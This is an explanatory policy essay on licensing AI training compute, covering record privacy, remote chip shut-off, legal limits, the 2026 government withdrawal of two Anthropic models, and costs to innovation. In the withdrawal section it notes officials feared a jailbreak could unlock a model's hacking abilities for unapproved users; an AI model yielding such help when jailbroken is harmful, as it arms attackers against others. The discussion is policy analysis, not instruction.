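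A regulator can also delete records after a set time, so that hackers can't steal them later and a future government can't use them for another purpose. But auditors may need old records to investigate a false report. One compromise is to keep monthly totals for years but delete detailed sensor readings after a few weeks, unless an investigation is under way.

Another way to protect privacy is to leave the detailed records with the company but make them hard to change secretly. Each day the company would run its log through a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code, and send the regulator only the code. If an auditor later asked for the log, the regulator could run the same calculation and check that the codes matched, since changing a single entry would produce a different code.

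A hash can fail to hide a very simple record. If a company with 10,000 chips hashed only its monthly total, there would be about 7.2 million possible whole numbers of chip-hours, and an ordinary computer could try them all within seconds. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the record before hashing it. A hash also can't show that the log was true.

Attestation could reveal even less, because the sealed processors that Petrie and colleagues propose could report only whether a training run stayed below a threshold. But a regulator that could ask about any threshold could soon work out the total by halving the range each time:

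questions needed = log₂(range / desired precision)

A regulator could find a total between zero and 10^25 FLOP to within 10^23 by asking only seven yes-or-no questions, so the law would have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit how often the regulator could ask. Yes-or-no answers work better for training thresholds than for caps on research, because enforcing a research cap also requires the regulator to check what each job was for. A "yes" would usually lead to a fuller inspection, so this method would best protect the privacy of companies well below the threshold.

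### Remote shut-off and Nvidia's objection

Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would give a regulator direct power over other people's property. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, objected to kill switches and backdoors in a company blog post in August 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to make exported chips report their location. He argued that these features would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit, and would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison with remote locking on phones, because the phone's owner controls that feature.

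The security concern is reasonable, though Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since it wanted to keep selling chips abroad. China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. Reber had a good historical example in the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting investigators decode them. The next year the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the encryption without giving the government access. Few people bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

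Supporters of licensed chips can reply that the mechanism's design can be public, which would let independent researchers look for flaws before chips go on sale. Location checks also don't require a shut-off switch. But publishing the design would not protect the licensing authority from attack. An attacker could steal its signing key and approve forbidden work, or disable its servers and stop renewals for every chip at once.

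Several independent organisations could share control of the key, so that a minimum number of them would have to sign each renewal. The choice of that number involves a trade-off. If more signatures are required, corrupt officials will find it harder to approve a dangerous project, but a few organisations can more easily shut down a legitimate one. This table assumes five keyholders, each with an independent 10% chance of being unable to sign:

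| Signatures needed | Refusals that block a renewal | Chance that a renewal fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 8% |

Accidental failures would be more common if the keyholders used the same software, and deliberate failures would be easier if the keyholders answered to the same government. The Clipper plan had the second problem because it split each chip's key between two agencies that were both in the executive branch.

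### Right-to-compute laws and home computers

In April 2025, Montana became the first US state to pass a "right to compute" law, which protects people's ability to own and use computing resources for lawful purposes. Under it, a government restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, such as preventing fraud or stopping a data centre from becoming a nuisance.

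Montana's law allows some regulation of compute. A state requirement to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would probably be easier to defend under this test than a permit requirement for every powerful home computer. Federal law overrides state law, so Montana could not block a licensing scheme passed by Congress. The state legislature could also repeal or amend the law.

Some hobbyists who oppose chip controls worry more about powerful home workstations, which people often build from old server parts, than about laptops. They expect today's data-centre chips to become affordable, so that a fixed limit would eventually cover home workstations. Others doubt that a regulator can separate AI chips from other chips, because graphics and AI use similar arithmetic. They predict manufacturers would sell chips just below any limit, and the government would respond by extending the rules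 to more and more computers.

Defenders of chip controls answer that today's rules could exempt home computers. AI chips are specialised for particular calculations and are much better than gaming cards at training large models. The law also draws many arbitrary lines, such as those in car safety tests, without monitoring everything people do. A few supporters accept that limits on consumer chips might become necessary if production grew much faster than expected. Governments could then issue tradable permits or require chips to be redesigned so that they are poor at AI training.

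The defenders are right about present hardware, but a fixed limit would affect more people as computing got cheaper. The 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. If prices kept falling by 30% a year, the same computing power would cost about $14,000 ten years later, which many small businesses and some hobbyists could afford. A law could raise the limit as home computers improved, but if algorithms improved too, those computers might be able to train models that once worried regulators. The regulator would then have to choose between protecting privacy at home and preserving the limit's original purpose.

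### Whether a licence restricts speech

US courts are especially suspicious of laws that require people to get permission before publishing. In 1999, a federal appeals panel struck down a licensing requirement for exporting encryption source code because it restricted speech in advance. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. In 2000, another appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code.

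It is less clear whether the same protection covers a model's weights. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that a computer produces. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections.

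A compute licence is easier to defend than a licence to publish weights, because it depends on how many chips someone uses rather than on what they want to say. In a 2002 case about permits for events in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court required clear standards and effective review by a judge, but did not impose the stricter procedures it requires for censorship. A compute regulator would have a much weaker case if it refused chips to a company because of the political views in its chatbot's answers.

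Secrecy rules for dangerous AI research would probably face the hardest First Amendment test. For a rule requiring approval to train AI models, the bigger problem may be whether an agency has the authority to impose it. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear permission from Congress before making decisions of vast economic and political importance. An agency that based a licensing scheme on an old law about another subject would probably be challenged for lacking that permission.

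### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

In June 2026, the US government showed that it could take an AI model off the market without a compute licensing system. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Fable was the publicly available version of Mythos (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

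The government seems to have acted because a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) might give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security improved, perhaps within weeks. That is a serious reason for a temporary restriction, but Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the directive as arbitrary because it came after release and did not rest on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive.

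In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Egan (2026) describes the directive as an unprecedented use of export controls. It was hard to challenge because US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, though not in this way.

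OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Earlier in June, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up an officially voluntary testing programme. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the programme was really a system of compulsory approval. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the results an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

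The administration reportedly finished a framework for the programme in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered or whether companies could share them with other governments. Developers can't easily comply with rules they haven't seen, and courts and journalists can't check whether officials apply them equally.

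Opponents of compute licensing can cite the events of June 2026 as evidence that officials will abuse any power to stop an AI company. Supporters can reply that officials already had that power and that a proper law would restrain it. Both arguments have some merit, because a published compute threshold would at least have applied to every developer, but licensing would let officials stop a project before the public knew it existed.

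### Safeguards for the licensing power

Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, treats the episode as further evidence that the industry needs a more stable system of regulation. Existing US law suggests several ways to provide one:

| Safeguard | How it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | The law states who needs a licence and the permitted reasons for refusing one | Developers can design projects to stay just outside the rules |
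| Deadlines | A project may begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects, as with trials of new drugs | An understaffed regulator could let a dangerous project begin |
| Appeal | An independent judge quickly reviews any refusal, and the regulator has to justify it | Some of the evidence may be secret or highly technical |
| Expiring emergency orders | An immediate suspension ends after 14 days unless a court extends it | A court may know less about the danger than the regulator |
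| Split control of keys | Several independent organisations must approve each chip renewal | A few of them could block lawful work |
| Limits on sharing data | Other agencies need a court order to see compute records | Evidence of an unrelated crime may take longer to reach the police |

A 14-day limit would have forced the government to justify the June directive to a judge before it ended. The DEA's delays of nearly ten months over revocations suggest that the deadline for ordinary decisions matters too. A company that wins its appeal after ten months may already have lost its customers, and waiting that long to stop a dangerous project would be just as bad.

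Emergency powers are the hardest part of a compute law to write. Requiring a court's permission before a suspension could leave a model that is helping people attack hospitals online for days, but without that requirement the regulator might call an ordinary dispute an emergency. The law could borrow the "imminent danger" test that the Controlled Substances Act sets for immediate suspensions. It could also require the regulator to publish its reasons within a few days, with only the dangerous technical details removed.

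These safeguards would work only if officials had to use the new law. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could avoid the deadlines and appeals by issuing another export-control directive. Congress would therefore also have to limit the use of export controls against models that American companies offer at home.

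## Estimating the cost to innovation and competition

Even a fairly run licensing system would take developers' time and money. What critics usually call the "cost to innovation" has at least four parts: compliance work, project delays, research that nobody attempts because of the rules, and protection of established companies from new competitors. A reporting duty mainly adds compliance work, while a licence can have all four effects. The last three are much harder to measure than the first.

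### Compliance work

The largest estimate of compliance costs is for the EU's AI Act as the European Commission first proposed it in 2021. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, calculated that it would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, and €31 billion over five years. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff disputed the method because it included the cost of setting up quality management systems, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros. The staff said most companies making AI systems already had them.

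These figures are a poor guide to the cost of a compute threshold because they cover "high-risk" uses of AI, such as critical infrastructure and vocational training, regardless of model size. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) gives a closer estimate, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. It put compliance at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model and called the cost "negligible". The Future Society, a nonprofit, was arguing for stricter rules at the time and made the estimate before legislators had agreed on the final Act.

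A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours if each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the developer would pay about $139 million. By The Future Society's percentages, compliance for an investment of that size would cost between $100,000 and $1.9 million. Even if compliance cost five times the higher figure, it would be less than 7% of the $139 million.

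SB 27 would require much more than the EU does, including monthly reports and independent checks. Becker said the cost of the evaluations was still undetermined, according to Focal News. The US Chamber of Commerce complained that a group of New York City bills would make companies prepare for rules that officials had not finished writing, and it predicted "significant compliance burdens without commensurate benefits for consumers" (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). The complaint about unfinished rules also applies to SB 27, which leaves both the cap and the waiting period blank.

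### Delay

Waiting for a licence can cost a developer far more than the paperwork. Suppose a developer has rented 32,000 chips for a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP, and the regulator takes 30 days longer than expected. If the chips sit idle, the developer loses about $46 million, a third of the cost of the run. It loses much less if it can use the chips for other work, or if it applied for the licence before renting them.

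The economist Ariel Stern measured a similar delay for high-risk medical devices, which need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. The first company to seek approval for a new type of device waited 7.2 months longer than the companies that followed it. Stern estimated that this delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a device to market, and found that small companies were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approvals became faster after the agency published objective guidelines.

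A compute regulator could publish guidelines too, although nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a very capable model is safe. Dean Ball, who also co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies instead of models, doubts that traditional regulators can adapt to AI "with sufficient haste" (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

If a government wants to slow AI development, delay is the purpose of the rule. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 because it might delay development by as much as a year, an estimate they call quite optimistic. A critic could accept the same forecast and object to the delay because new medicines and other benefits might also arrive later. The two sides disagree mostly about how dangerous faster development would be, which can't be settled by estimating compliance costs.

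### Research that nobody attempts

The Center for Data Innovation's €31 billion estimate excluded abandoned investment and the risk that start-up founders would "find it easier to set up shop elsewhere". Economists can't count projects that never began, but they can compare what companies do before and after a rule takes effect. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues did this for Google's app store when the EU's privacy regulation, the GDPR, came into force in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and new ones arrived at roughly half the previous rate.

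The GDPR applied to small app makers as well as large ones, so a compute rule that exempts small developers should discourage fewer projects than the GDPR did. It could still affect companies just below its threshold. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes a worry that SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff" that would encourage developers to stay slightly below 10^26 FLOP or $500 million in revenue.

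French labour law similarly imposes stricter rules on firms once they reach 50 employees. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that firms just below this threshold innovated less when their markets grew, because growth would have brought them under those rules. They estimated that this reduced innovation across the French economy by more than 5%. The AI industry has far fewer firms, so the percentage probably does not apply to it, but a developer approaching SB 27's $1 billion threshold would have the same reason to innovate less.

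Licensing could also hinder safety research, as it has hindered research on Schedule I drugs. An independent group that needs a large model to study deception might give up if approval takes longer than its grant lasts.

### Protection of established companies

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, thinks AI licences would mainly benefit the companies that hold them. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a licence "inherently an anti-competitive, anti-innovative vehicle for incumbent enrichment". Broadcasters originally had to meet expectations about fairness, competition and diversity of voices in return for their FCC licences to use the airwaves, but the industry persuaded officials to weaken or drop many of these conditions. Wheeler would instead have a new agency set standards for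 the effects of all AI products, without requiring licences.

Radio licences exclude competitors partly because two stations can't use the same frequency in the same place. A compute regulator would not have to limit the number of licences, so it could avoid creating the quasi-monopolies that Wheeler saw. He recognises that AI models are not scarce in the way airwaves are, and argues that this makes licensing impractical because people could run free, open models without permission, much as pirate stations broadcast from attics. His experience is better evidence that licence conditions weaken over time than that compute licences would shut out rivals.

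Research on occupational licences, which US states require of barbers, electricians and many other workers, shows that they reduce entry. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung estimated that licensing reduces the supply of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%. A 2015 White House review of earlier studies reported that licensing raised prices by 3% to 16%, often without clearly improving quality. But paperwork is a smaller obstacle for a developer that already has to pay $139 million for chips than months of compulsory training are for a barber. The bigger risk for a new AI company is that officials will take longer to approve an applicant they do not know.

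Ball's alternative would reduce that risk by letting private bodies compete to oversee developers. He calls a central regulator "suboptimal" on practical and political grounds. Under his plan, the government would authorise several private bodies, and each developer could choose one. A developer that met its chosen body's standards would receive protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. A developer that found one body too slow could go to another.

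The plan gives up some safety in return. People harmed by a customer's misuse would lose a chance to sue the developer, and a reckless company could opt out and accept the legal risk. Private bodies might also attract clients by being lenient, as the Gujarat auditors did when factories chose and paid them. Ball includes safeguards against this. He has since joined OpenAI, one of the companies that could benefit from the protection.

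### How many developers the thresholds cover

Defenders of compute rules reply that high thresholds affect only a handful of companies. Becker's figure of five laboratories for SB 27 is the most recent count. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed detailed rules to carry out Executive Order 14110's reporting duties and expected them to apply to no more than 15 companies. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* reproduces an Epoch AI chart that names six large models from five American companies. Several of the six models fell below SB 53's threshold.

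| Rule | Threshold | Estimated coverage |
|---|---|---|
| SB 27 | $1 billion in yearly research spending and a model above 10^25 FLOP | Five developers (December 2026) |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | A set amount of yearly spending | Five to ten US companies (2025) |
| SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue for the heaviest duties | A few models (2025) |
| Proposed US reporting rule | 10^26 operations for a model, or 10^20 per second for a cluster | At most 15 companies (2024) |
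| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | More than 30 models (June 2025) |

The older figures are probably too low now. If a developer's largest model took 10^25 FLOP to train and its training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, in line with the long-run trend, its largest model will pass 10^26 FLOP in about 18 months. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. There will be fewer developers than models, because each large company trains several.

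A fixed threshold also covers cheaper projects each year. This table uses the same chips and rental price as before, and assumes that computing costs keep falling by 30% a year:

| Training run | Cost today | Cost in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $14,000 | $2,300 |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.4 million | $230,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | $2.3 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | $23 million |

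A well-funded start-up could pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP today, and in five years some university laboratories could too. Ball warns that fixed thresholds will eventually cover small firms "that might lack the ability to comply". The argument that licensing would affect only a handful of companies does not hold for the international agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which would require approval for a training run costing $14,000.

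Spending and revenue tests exempt small firms even as their models grow. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions as a response to this growth. A threshold could instead rise with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expected that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest in training compute would add only 14 to 16 models a year. But it would gradually stop covering models that regulators had once considered dangerous enough to test.

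### Whether the leading companies would gain

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale. Critics suspected that he and other industry leaders wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape a regulator's decisions for their own benefit.

The fight over SB 53 offers only partial support for the suspicion. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology companies lobbied against the bill and legislators weakened it. Companies that wanted strict rules to keep rivals out would have had little reason to oppose the bill. But companies might still welcome mild rules they helped write, particularly if those rules replaced tougher ones. AI companies were also divided. Anthropic supported SB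 53 early, although it said it would prefer a consistent federal approach, according to Shen and Lim.

SB 27 would restrict the leading AI companies most, and start-ups that spend less than $1 billion would be exempt. Mowshowitz argues that the bill is not regulatory capture, because it would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage.

The bill could still protect the leaders from a challenger that grows past $1 billion. If research were capped at 40% of a company's compute, an established company that uses 50% for research would have to cut that research by a fifth. A newer company with few customers might use 80% for research, and would have to cut it by half or find enough customers to double its total compute. The same percentage cap therefore favours companies that already have many customers. One remedy would be to let every company use a fixed number of chip-hours for research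 before the percentage applied. This would let challengers catch up, but more companies would then be working near the frontier.

Much of the industry's early response to SB 27 came from individual employees. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bill urgent and hoped Google would support it, according to Mowshowitz. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote that governments would have to "define the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, though he did not endorse a compute cap. Microsoft's accompanying paper recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on automated AI research, Newsweek reports.

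A common limit can help competitors do something that each would avoid alone, so support from inside the industry does not prove regulatory capture. When Becker introduced the bill, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler said that companies understood the danger but were "not willing to risk falling behind", according to White. A leading company might sincerely want that pressure removed and also profit from keeping its lead.

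### Exemptions, deadlines and public compute

Exempting academic research would do little to reduce safety today, because few universities can afford a training run above the current thresholds. Companies could abuse the exemption by paying a university to do work they would need a licence to do themselves. The law could prevent this by setting a compute limit for exempt projects and excluding any whose results go first to a large developer.

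The EU has a much wider exemption. Its AI Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. This protects early experiments from paperwork, but models can do harm before release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An exemption this wide would also defeat a cap on research, since most of the compute the cap is meant to limit goes to unreleased work.

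Deadlines with automatic approval limit the cost of delay. Under the 30-day rule for US drug trials, the developer in the earlier example could plan its chip rental around a known date. But if an understaffed regulator received six applications a month and could examine only four, a third of the projects would begin without review. The law could let the regulator extend the deadline once for the largest projects, so that smaller projects would be the first to go unreviewed when staff were short.

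Public compute can also help new entrants, by giving them access to chips. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud cluster. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as infrastructure for start-ups and researchers at the University of California. The law only sets up a consortium to design a framework for creating it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Renting 10,000 chips for such a cluster would cost about $175 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. Public compute gives up little safety as long as the operator checks its users. But a cluster of that size could train a model above the EU's threshold in about a month, so it would need the same meters as a private one.

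### One national rule

Many companies would rather follow one national law than a different law in each state. The Chamber of Commerce says most small businesses in New York are concerned about differing state rules on AI and privacy. The bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act would create a federal framework and bar states and cities from regulating AI model development for three years.

Overlapping state laws probably cost frontier developers little at present, because the laws are similar. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that California, New York and Illinois, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, share the same core priorities, chiefly that developers publish and follow safety plans. Brookings adds that companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states, so California's law already works as a national standard.

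Compute caps would make the case for a single rule much stronger, because a developer that can publish two slightly different reports still has only one pool of compute. If California capped research at 40% and New York at 30%, a company subject to both would have to keep to 30% everywhere. If the two states also counted compute differently, the company might not be able to tell which cap was stricter.

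How much a national rule would reduce safety depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard, partly because of its weak verification, and quotes Newsom's own view that the bill "does a little, not enough". If Congress adopted a similar disclosure law and barred states from going further, SB 27's cap and AB 1's embedded evaluators could not take effect. States also could not test other approaches. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California's experiment can give federal lawmakers real-world evidence.

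Three years is a long time to block new state rules. If better algorithms keep halving the compute required every nine months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP when the law passes will take about 6 × 10^24 when the bar expires, which is below both the EU's threshold and SB 27's. Congress could shorten the bar or delay it until a federal regulator has the staff and legal power to enforce the national rule. It could also block only state laws on subjects that a federal duty covers. California could then keep its cap if Congress dealt only with disclosure, but companies would still face conflicting rules if other states set their own caps.
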